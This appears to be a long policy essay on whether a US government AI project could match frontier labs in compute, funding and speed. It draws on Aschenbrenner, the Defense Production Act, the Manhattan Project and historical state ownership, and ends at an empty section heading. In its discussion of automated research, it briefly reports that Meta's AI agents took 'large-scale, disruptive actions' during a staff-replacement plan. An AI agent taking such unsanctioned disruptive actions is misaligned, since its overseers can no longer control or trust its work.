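# Whether a Government-Run AI Project Could Match Private Labs in Speed, Compute and Funding

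## What a government-run AI project would be and what it would have to match

In a government-run AI project, a government controls the goals, budget and operations of an effort to develop the most capable AI models, whether or not it employs the staff. No democracy appears to run one now. Several have paid to train smaller models, but private companies known as frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do the most advanced work. These companies raise money from investors and customers, buy or rent chips, and decide for themselves when to train and release models.

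People who want a government-run AI project usually want it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Some want to stay ahead of China, and others don't trust private companies with such a dangerous technology. Either way, the government would have to find as much money and computing power as the private labs have, and move about as quickly. Whether it could depends a good deal on where the project starts.

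### Three versions of the project

A government could build a project from nothing. Congress would give an agency a mandate and a budget, and the agency would find a site with enough electricity, buy chips, hire researchers and train its own models. The whole National Intelligence Program, which covers the civilian spy agencies and much else, received $78.1 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. Even with a budget that large, the new agency would start with no chips and no employees who had ever trained a frontier model. Matching the labs would therefore depend on how fast it could turn money into working data centers and experienced staff while the labs kept growing.

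The state could instead nationalize existing labs, meaning that it acquires ownership or full control of them, and it may then consolidate them by merging their chips, staff and models. If Washington merged two leading labs, the result would begin with more talent and more trained models than either lab had alone, so the difficulty would be keeping the lead rather than catching up. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes this point about China, where the state has far more power to compel. A nationalized lab there could fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing, if it lost its best researchers or worked more slowly. According to the same essay, a direct takeover in the United States would set off disputes over pay, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the constitution. Labs also rent much of their computing from cloud companies,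 so a government that seized a lab would get its contracts for those machines but not the machines.

In a publicly directed partnership, the government sets the aims and pays some of the cost, while private firms still own or operate most of the equipment. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is roughly this kind of partnership. The Department of Energy leads it and, according to TRT World, plans to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud services, AI models and federal scientific data. The order requires the energy secretary to count "resources available through industry partners" as well as the department's own machines (Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025).

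A partnership can include the labs' own capacity, so "matching the labs" is an odd test for it. Better tests are how much of that capacity the government can direct and whether its money pays for anything the firms would not have built anyway. The Genesis Mission is a weak guide to both because it aims at scientific discovery, not at training the most capable general models, and Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* noted that the order named neither a budget nor a source of appropriations.

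These versions overlap more than their descriptions suggest. The state can gradually gain control through contracts, rules and equity stakes without any transfer of ownership, which is often called soft nationalization. A partnership could therefore move a long way towards a takeover before anyone called it one.

### The yardsticks

Money is the most obvious thing to compare, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. Companies report capital expenditure (capex), which is what they spend in a year on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Capex excludes operating costs such as salaries, electricity and rented computing. A lab that rents its chips may therefore report little capex, because its cloud provider reports the spending on them instead. A fair comparison uses either the full annual cost of both the government project and the lab, or the capex of both, with the cloud provider's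 share added to the lab's.

The size of a training run is measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make the model. Hardware stocks are usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would supply the same capacity. A newer chip counts as several. Power supply is measured in megawatts, and in practice it often limits how many chips a site can hold.

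A rough calculation shows how these units hang together. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in the number formats common in training. Real runs achieve only part of that, so assume 40 percent. Then 100,000 such chips running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform

100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Each chip draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring that to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so the whole cluster would need around 140 megawatts.

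A state project could match a lab's largest training run with far fewer chips than the lab owns. A company with a million H100-equivalents may use most of them to serve customers and only a fraction for its largest training run, while a state project with no customers could use nearly all of its chips for training. Those chips would have to be in one well-connected cluster, though, rather than spread across a dozen agencies.

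Pace is the hardest measure to define because it depends on the start and end dates chosen. The useful measure is the number of months from the decision to build until the chips are running at the intended scale. Using the dates of announcements or opening ceremonies can make the builder look faster. Much of a government timetable can pass before construction begins. The Genesis order gave the Energy Department 90 days just to identify the computing resources already available, and Converge Digest reported further milestones running to 270 days, ending in an initial operating capability. The labs also keep growing, so a project that took three years to reach the level the labs had when it began would still be three years behind, or more if their growth sped up in the meantime.

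### How a government would pay, buy and hire

A company can sign contracts for a data center once its board approves, as long as investors or lenders agree. A US agency needs an appropriation, a law by which Congress lets it commit money for a stated purpose. The president can create a task force on his own, but he cannot give it tens of billions of dollars that Congress has not approved. Agencies don't always get what they ask for, even for work that both parties regard as vital. According to ExecutiveGov, funding for the intelligence program fell from $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024 to $73.3 billion in 2025, then rose to $78.1 billion in 2026, about $3.8 billion less than requested. An established agency could withstand swings of that size, but they would be harder to manage for a project that had to grow several-fold in a few years and sign long contracts for power and chips.

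The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president give national defense orders priority over all others, a power no lab has. The government, or a contractor acting for it, places a "rated order", which the supplier generally has to accept and, if there is a conflict, fill before unrated orders. The supplier then passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so the priority extends to components. Rated orders are graded DO or DX, and DX orders go before DO orders. For an AI project, this could mean getting chips, transformers and gas turbines before other buyers.

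A priority order moves existing chip output from one customer to another without adding to it, and the customers who lose out might well be the labs. The government also still has to pay for the chips, which requires appropriations. A separate part of the Act lets it finance new industrial capacity through loans, purchases and purchase commitments, but this adds to supply only once the factories are built. The Act also binds only companies under US jurisdiction, while Taiwanese plants make most of the world's leading AI chips. So far, the government has used the Act in AI for something much milder. President Biden's 2023 executive order drew on it to make developers share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review.

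Researchers on a government-run project would not have to be civil servants. Most US national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design the country's nuclear weapons, are government-owned and contractor-operated. The government owns the site and sets the mission, while a contractor hires the scientists and runs the laboratory. This allows more freedom over pay than the federal salary scale does. A new project could use this arrangement, and so could a government takeover of private labs that kept their existing management.

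### How the question reached politics

The idea was mostly confined to AI circles until 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read series of essays that the US government would be drawn into running an AGI project. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended in its annual report that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

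The Commission's specific proposals were closer to a partnership with private companies than to the closed state laboratory that the comparison with the wartime atomic bomb project suggests. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give a DX rating, the higher DPA priority, to items that the AI industry needs. These measures would have eased two of the constraints described above, yearly budgets and the queue for equipment, while keeping the labs in private ownership and leaving private firms to do the building.

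The subject came up again in early 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better" if building AGI were a government project. He added "I obviously don't know", and said that such a project "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Futurism, which reported the exchange, presented him as expecting nationalization in the long term, but in the quoted remarks he only doubts whether private companies are the right ones to build AGI and guesses that they will keep doing so. In the same report, the journalist Casey Newton took Altman not to want nationalization, "at least not right now". Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warned that Silicon Valley would bring nationalization on itself if it took away white-collar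 jobs while refusing to work with the military. His argument is about what might provoke a takeover, not whether one would perform well.

The Cairo Review cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that has since mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. It interprets the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning rather than of imminent policy, which seems right for a draft.

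### US policy in December 2026

The federal government currently buys from the labs, tests their models and increasingly tries to supervise them, but it does not run them. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An executive order the following month made it US policy to promote AI innovation and security "by working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). According to an essay in The Cairo Review, the order rejected any licensing of frontier models and set up a voluntary route for officials to examine them before release. President Trump also showed an interest in public equity stakes in the labs, but the essay concluded that the United States was not close to formal nationalization.

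In September Trump promised an AI force modelled on the Space Force, according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The Space Force is a military branch with its own personnel and appropriations. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on October 4 is much smaller ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). It is a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that will coordinate federal efforts and report to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", but Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the task force will not function as a research laboratory or technology company.

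No budget for the force appears to be public. The Hindustan Times reported after the launch that the White House had released no detailed information about the force, and quoted Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. This hardly matters for a body that writes recommendations, but it would matter a great deal if the force grew into an actual project, because Congress would have to approve the funding.

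The force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to report to the president, until around February 12, 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is to cover AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, among other things. The force also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a separate study of risks. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Defense undersecretary Emil Michael, one of the force's vice chairs, is to build a system for labs to warn the government of breaches and hacks.

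On November 5 the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and to work with Clayton's task force. Announcing it, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

On December 3, members of Clayton's force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the voluntary accord on internal controls that the companies signed in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, and the companies aim to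 have independent board committees review their compliance by then. None of these commitments gives the government any chips, staff or models, and the companies still decide how fast they build.

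## The case that a government project would be faster

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected Washington to go much further than task forces and voluntary accords. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He offers this mainly as a prediction, though he also thinks such a project is the only sane option.

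Speed is only part of his case. Most of the chapter is about espionage, safety and who should command such a powerful technology, and he wants the democracies to be able to "spend some of our lead" on making it safe. But he also thinks only a government project could reliably beat authoritarian states, by bringing the best scientists, all the available chips and trillions of dollars into one effort.

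### Aschenbrenner's premises and how they have fared

The argument starts from a forecast that AI will become decisive for national security. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could settle a war, and that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. A government that believed this would act as governments do in wartime, and that would account for much of the project's speed.

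Part of this forecast has come true, as officials already treat some AI models as security matters. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In June the US government cited national security authorities when it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer, according to the statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*. Treating models this way is still far from believing that AI will decide wars, and President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times'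 *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Aschenbrenner's next premise is that private firms can't protect what they build. If China can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), an American lead is worth very little. He thinks that stopping a determined intelligence service would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection for data centers, and that only a government can provide some of this. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a report by the research institute RAND that found preventing such theft may be impossible without government assistance. But the government could assist a private lab without controlling it, for example by guarding its buildings and vetting its staff while the lab still decides what to train.

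He also expected the discovery of Chinese infiltration at the labs to help push Washington to act. A somewhat similar case arose in November 2026, when Nvidia opened an investigation into its chief executive's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, according to Truthdig's *The CEO and the Spy*. But Nvidia designs chips and isn't one of the labs he had in mind, and the case had not led to a government project by early December.

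Aschenbrenner's forecast that Washington will respond late and then move very fast rests on two precedents. Officials played down Covid until March 2020, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The atomic bomb effort began in 1939 with an ineffective advisory committee and became a full-scale program only in December 1941. A defender of Aschenbrenner could say that Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is today's version of the 1939 committee. Its report is meant to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The comparison may turn out to be right, since Aschenbrenner's forecast window runs into 2028. But most advisory committees don't lead to anything like the Manhattan Project, so the existence of this one is weak evidence that such a project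 will follow.

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the labs then merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He imagines a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He says the military might employ the researchers, but he doesn't expect it to. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

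Nothing like this had happened by late 2026, and some events have made it harder. Anthropic floated on the stock market in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*), so a merger would now have to satisfy public shareholders too. Government pressure has also met resistance in court. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, according to a Fortune report relayed by SoylentNews, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge found the label to be unlawful retaliation (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026, *The Wire*). The nearest thing to a voluntary handover was preliminary talks about companies ceding some shares to the government (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*). A minority shareholding would give the government a share of the profits but wouldn't combine the companies' chips or staff.

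The last premise is that Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. So far, companies have supplied the huge sums. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt of *The New Yorker*, who counts among Aschenbrenner's successes his prediction that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defense budget by 2027. Congress has been considering much smaller amounts. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would give $100 million a year, one ten-thousandth of $1 trillion, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models.

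Congress may also become less supportive of a building program. Democrats won both chambers in November, and some prominent members want to halt construction. According to Heffernan's hostile commentary, *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would bar new AI data centers above 20 megawatts and upgrades to existing ones, whether federal or private. Trump supports a rapid expansion of data centers and would presumably veto the bill, but the new Congress seems unlikely to appropriate trillions for more of them.

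So far Aschenbrenner has been much better at predicting AI and private investment than at predicting the government. In 2024 he expected superintelligence by 2030, but in a November 2026 letter to his hedge fund's investors he predicted it for 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). If he is right, a project that began in 2028 would have almost no time to build anything of its own and would have to take over what the labs already had.

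### Where the extra speed would come from

Even if every premise were true, a government project would be faster only if it could do something that separate companies can't. Supporters have four possible advantages in mind and tend not to distinguish between them.

One is pooled computing power. Rival labs divide the available chips between them, so none can attempt the training run that all of them could manage together. Suppose that three labs own equal numbers of chips, and that the compute used in the largest runs quadruples every year. A merger would triple the compute available for one run, which is worth

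ln 3 / ln 4 ≈ 0.8 years of growth,

or between nine and ten months. The merged project would get this gain once. To keep pulling ahead, it would also have to add chips faster than the labs would have done separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, has estimated how large a run a national project could attempt on the assumption that it gets both the pooled chips and a great deal more money. Pooling would bring little if the labs' chips, which sit at many different sites, could not work efficiently on the same run. They could still handle separate experiments, but then the project would gain more experiments rather than a much larger model.

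Supporters also claim that a government could spend more than investors will risk. A state can pay for security that no company could sell, so it could keep spending after investors no longer expected a return. The supporters have a point, because bondholders increasingly doubt that the long-term contracts between computing providers and the labs will pay off, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. But extra money would give a government project no advantage if the labs can already raise as much as they can usefully spend and are waiting for chips and electricity instead.

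Aschenbrenner's own recent forecasts weaken this part of the case. He now expects the frontier labs' combined annualized revenue to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Companies earning that much would need government money far less. If he is wrong and investors pull out, government money would matter more, but Congress would have to appropriate huge sums for a technology that investors had just abandoned.

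Unlike the labs, the government can legally put its own orders first, and it might also be able to keep chips away from everyone else. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, appears to let the president control the distribution of scarce supplies, which could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the project. She adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The federal government also owns a lot of land, and a project built there might avoid some of the state permit freezes that Heffernan complains about.

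A government project that deprived its American rivals of chips would finish ahead of them even if it moved no faster than they had, but this would not help the United States against China. Priority in buying supplies speeds up the national effort as a whole only where it displaces buyers outside AI. If the labs already buy nearly all of the best chips, there are few other buyers to displace. Electrical transformers and gas turbines have more customers outside the industry, so priority could help more with power than with chips.

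The last argument is that a merger would end duplicated work. Aschenbrenner observes that the leading labs have stopped publishing their key methods, so each may use months and a lot of computing power rediscovering what another already knows. Senator Mark Warner made a similar point when he raised the possibility of merging several AI companies and remarked that the country had one Manhattan Project, not three.

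How much time merging the labs would save depends on how similar their research is and how long their secrets last. If they are mostly trying different things, a merger has little duplication to remove and might cancel the approach that would have worked. If rivals work out each other's methods within weeks, sharing them officially saves only those weeks. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. If that is roughly right, secrecy between American labs may not be slowing them down very much.

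### Running the labs without their staff

The common objection that a lab's best researchers would leave if the government seized it may soon stop mattering, according to an argument from 2026. Once AI systems can write the code, run the experiments and design the next model, a government with the trained models and enough chips could continue the research with a few operators. It could then impose strict secrecy without worrying about resignations. Aschenbrenner made a related point in a 2024 footnote about a different danger. He wrote that a lab's chief executive could stage a coup without the employees' cooperation, because AI would have taken over most of their work by then.

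His November letter includes figures from the labs that seem to support this. According to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese report on the letter, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) at Anthropic now work 19 hours for every hour of human research. At OpenAI, agents do about eight days of work per human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. These ratios show that researchers delegate a great deal, but not that the agents could manage alone, because 19 hours of agent work may depend on the hour in which a person chose the problem and checked the result.

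The same report gives an estimate by METR, which measures what AI models can do. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that as of October 2026 the company was progressing on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. The effect is large, but it would look much the same whether AI was replacing researchers or making them more productive. The estimate also leaves out poorly defined tasks, such as deciding which research direction to drop, where experienced people probably matter most.

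Aschenbrenner expects Claude, Anthropic's model, to automate 95 percent of the company's research by November 2027, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*. Even then, if the other 5 percent included setting priorities and noticing when a training run had gone wrong, a government project that lost the people who did that work could stall. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this will accelerate AI capabilities. According to an Ars Technica report summarized by AI Forecast Ledger, Meta abandoned a plan to replace people with agents, which included cutting some teams by 60 percent, and its agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions". Meta's teams aren't a frontier lab's core researchers,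 so this is only suggestive.

The argument also assumes that the seized models would work reliably for their new owners and that someone would notice if they didn't, which is hard when the people who know the models' faults have left. A lab could test the central assumption by leaving a research program to its agents for several months, with almost no input from its researchers. If progress slowed sharply, a state could not yet do without the staff.

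If the agents passed to the government, a takeover would not necessarily slow the lab down. But a private lab with the same agents and chips would be just as fast, so any advantage for the state would have to come from pooled resources, more money, legal priority or less duplicated work. A takeover would also be hard to time, because the government needs the staff until the research is automated, and after that the labs may be moving so fast that even a short interruption would lose a lot of progress.

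### Supporters who want something other than speed

Many people who favor public ownership or control of AI don't claim it would be faster. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take a dangerous technology away from oligarchs. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, looks to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electric utility founded in the 1930s, as a model for curbing private power over computing and electricity. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders have proposed publicly developed models as an alternative to corporate ones. These may be good reasons for a public project, but they would hold even if it were slower.

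The politicians who want public stakes in AI companies are mostly interested in the money. Bernie Sanders wants the government to hold 50 percent of the big AI companies, partly to secure some of the profits for the workers most affected, according to Dolan. He also sponsors the data center moratorium, so his support for public ownership can hardly count as support for speed. Trump has spoken of "a partnership with the American public". Kalash (2026) points out in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a small public stake could give the companies political cover and legitimacy.

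Altman said a government AGI project "might be better", but he gave no sign that he meant faster. In the same exchange he called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important". The US-China commission that called for a race to AGI clearly wanted speed, but it wanted private firms to do the work.

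## The case that a government project would be slower

Adam Thierer, a longtime advocate of lightly regulated technology markets, opposes every kind of government control over AI, from outright ownership to small public shareholdings. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that such control would weaken the competition that made American technology companies successful. Much of the essay is about censorship and cronyism. On speed, he claims that markets are a "discovery process", in which many firms try different ideas and find out which ones work. If the state owned the labs, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop through reviews and administrative proceedings. Thierer notes that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years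 ago. An official choosing which firms to support back then could easily have missed them.

### The record of state control

Most of the cases in the R Street Institute essay come from regulated industries. In the late 1970s President Carter asked the economist Alfred Kahn to fix the problems of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the board protected the airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer sees the same pattern in American communications, where public ownership of the airwaves, licensing, and controls on prices and entry created protected monopolies and, he says, stagnant markets. He also cites OECD reports of political interference and lost efficiency at state-owned companies. His most recent industrial case is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used the government's special stake to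 stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

Thierer doesn't measure a delay in any of these cases. In aviation and communications, the government mostly regulated private companies and kept new ones out, so these cases mainly show what happens when the state protects firms from competition. They are relevant to a project that merges the labs and bans everyone else from frontier training, but much less relevant to a public lab that competes with private ones.

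In *Unnatural Monopoly*, Thierer (1994) examined how AT&T's Bell System came to dominate the telephone industry. Melugin (2021), in *Antitrust's Greatest Misses*, draws on Thierer's work to argue that competition was flourishing before the government intervened. After AT&T's first patents expired in 1893 and 1894, independent companies started up in areas AT&T served badly and then moved into its own territory.

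The federal government took over the telephone system for a year from July 31, 1918. *One System, Universal Service?* (2018) calls the takeover "brief (and nominal)", so the episode is weak evidence of how well a state runs a technology. Its aftermath may be more relevant to AI. Janson and Yoo conclude that the Postmaster General played a significant part in turning the industry back into a monopoly. A takeover of the AI labs that was meant to be temporary could likewise leave fewer competitors.

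Unlike the United States, most countries nationalized their telephone networks, and Technology Policy Institute's *Proposal for Government-Owned 5G Network Ignores History, Everything Else We Know* (2018) describes state ownership as bad for innovation. The United States is an awkward comparison, though, because it had a protected private monopoly for most of the 20th century. According to American Heritage, long-distance competition came only after microwave links let rivals challenge AT&T without duplicating its network. Those links grew out of radar, which governments had paid to develop.

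*The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, a follow-up essay from the R Street Institute, blames Germany's slow broadband rollout on Deutsche Telekom, which the federal government still partly owned after privatization and which defended its old copper network. The essay contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, but the Norwegian and Swedish states also hold large stakes in their former telephone monopolies, Telenor and Telia, so state ownership alone can't explain the difference.

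The Airbus case in the same essay is more persuasive. The A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule, and the French president and German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. Members of Congress might similarly fight to keep an AI data center in their district after the project no longer needed it. Still, R Street concedes that Airbus succeeded in challenging Boeing.

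In an op-ed for The Hill, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform claims that the Defense Department delayed the internet by as much as 17 years by restricting access to ARPANET, its early computer network. He dates the end of the delay to January 1, 1983, when a common set of protocols first linked the separate networks. But the Defense Department had paid for those protocols, and 17 years earlier it was only beginning to plan ARPANET. Erwin seems to count the whole time it took to build the technology as delay.

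### Doubts about the Manhattan Project comparison

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts most of his technical forecast. It considers it plausible that spending, computing power and algorithmic efficiency will each grow a hundredfold, that the resulting models will be able to automate all cognitive jobs, and that military competition will depend on them. But it denies that state control follows. Every tank and missile relies on electricity, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for electricity. Private firms also developed much of the steel and computing that armies use, and the government is often not their largest customer.

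Governments can usually protect a military technology by keeping only the last few steps secret. A rival that has electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the right engineers and blueprints. In the same way, the Pentagon could buy a general AI model and add its own classified data and tools. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their supply chain.

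The disagreement is therefore about whether an advanced model is more like electricity or more like a bomb. In 2024 there was decent evidence that it was more like electricity. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, but 14 to 23 percent when it worked inside Devin, a coding agent from another company. Much of the value came from what others had built around the model. The later ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is some evidence that advanced models are more like a bomb, but the US government imposed the ban without running the lab.

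The reply is a prediction about what governments will do, not direct evidence that a state project would be slow. But it makes such a project harder to justify, because if the government can get the military benefits as a customer, any time lost in a takeover is wasted. A reader's comment on the essay adds that governments may react too late, when the models, methods and chips have already spread too widely for them to take control.

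Rebecca Gibbons criticizes the comparison for a different reason. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she objects to treating AI as a race like the one for the bomb, and cites the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called it "Manhattan Project 2". She wants to create "space and time" for the government to deal with the dangers, which may mean delaying the release of more capable models and strictly limiting AI's ability to improve itself. She worries that AI is moving too fast, and doesn't claim that a state project would be slower.

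Her argument does suggest one source of delay. The US military keeps nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", a standard called surety, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely. In the War on the Rocks essay, she says surety looks much harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear weapons. A government project that tried to meet that standard would probably be somewhat slower, and she would presumably consider the delay worthwhile.

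The Manhattan Project was fast. Even a critical 2022 account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says it produced the bomb sooner than would otherwise have happened. But the US government started and oversaw the whole project, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* notes. It had no private bomb makers to catch up with or disrupt. Private firms already lead in AI, and for this reason participants in a forecasting exercise described in Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* doubted that direct government management was feasible.

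### Fewer independent attempts

Even a project that bought its chips quickly and kept its staff could be slower if it tried fewer ideas. Suppose that progress depends on a method nobody has found yet, and that each of four labs has a 30 percent chance of finding it in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76,

or 76 percent, against 30 percent for one lab alone. If these odds stay the same from year to year, the average wait is about 1.3 years with four labs and 3.3 years with one. A merged project would have more chips and researchers than any single lab, so its chance should be higher than 30 percent, but it would need to reach 76 percent to break even.

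Real labs are less independent than this. They hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers and mostly build on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A simple way to include this is to assume that with probability *c* all four labs are following the same idea and succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. (In this model, *c* is also the correlation between any two labs' results.) The chance of at least one success becomes

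0.3*c* + 0.76(1 − *c*).

At a correlation of 0.3 this is about 62 percent, at 0.8 it is 39 percent, and at 1 the four labs do no better than a single lab.

The same formula applies to four teams inside one project. They would probably be more alike than four firms, because one director would choose their leaders and decide which results counted as promising. If the correlation is 0.3 between firms and 0.8 between teams, the firms have a 62 percent chance and the project 39 percent. To match the firms, each team would need a 54 percent chance of its own rather than 30 percent. Shared chips and research might raise it that much, so we can't tell which approach would do better without real estimates of how alike the teams would be and how much sharing would help them.

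The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) describes a government-funded project that lost to a private one. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, led the best-funded attempt at powered flight, with $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His plane crashed, and the Wrights flew nine days later. If the country had allowed only one attempt, it would probably have been Langley's. The story is famous partly because the underdogs won, so it doesn't show how often they do.

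Independent attempts matter less when researchers already know what to build. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the AI race as relying on known mathematics and model architectures, with innovation mostly in refinement and access to chips. If that is right, merging the labs' chips could be worth more than keeping the labs separate. But one lab can find an important refinement before the others. In September 2024, OpenAI released a model trained to reason at length before answering, and several rivals had their own within about six months. The rivals may already have been close, which would mean the labs' research was highly correlated. If they instead followed because OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, the whole industry gained from one lab's decision to try it.

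Competition doesn't guarantee many independent attempts at frontier AI. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* observes that a handful of platforms came to dominate search, social media and mobile operating systems. If the number of frontier labs fell to two without government involvement, merging them into a government project would eliminate fewer independent attempts.

### Weaker incentives and slower decisions

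A private lab that falls behind can lose customers, investors and staff, so its managers have a strong reason to drop an approach that isn't working. The managers of a single national project would have no domestic rival to prove them wrong. They might also have no customers to help pay for the next model and find faults in the current one. *The US can lose the modern tech arms race* contrasts nuclear weapons, which depended on federal money, with semiconductors, where revenue from successful products helped attract investment in new ones. The contrast is somewhat overstated, since two federal programs, the Minuteman missile and Apollo, bought most of the early integrated circuits.

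Competition with China would give a national project some urgency, but it would be less useful for correcting mistakes, because a secret Chinese program would reveal little about which methods worked. However, private labs lose chips and attention to serving customers, and a protected organization can do excellent science. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor while AT&T dominated the telephone business. AEI's *On AI's 70th Birthday, a Warning About Excessive Regulation* remarks that "history does not provide control groups" when discussing whether antitrust action against AT&T and IBM slowed AI. The same caution applies equally to claims that monopoly or state control slowed a technology.

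Public accountability would slow decisions too. The head of a private lab can cancel a training run and give the chips to another team the same day. The head of a government project might have to justify that decision to auditors and congressional committees. They would also be more likely to punish officials for a billion-dollar failure than for not trying an experiment, which gives officials a reason to choose projects that are unlikely to fail and document them thoroughly.

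Political changes can interrupt work for reasons unrelated to its quality. *The US can lose the modern tech arms race* was written by a former employee of Sandia, one of the national laboratories, who left partly because DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, was canceling contracts based on keywords. Secrecy would protect a government project from some of these interruptions, as it protected the Manhattan Project, but a project that cost trillions would be hard to hide from Congress. Some delay may be worthwhile, because AI executives, Gibbons complains, face few consequences when they cause harm.

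### Parallel teams inside one project

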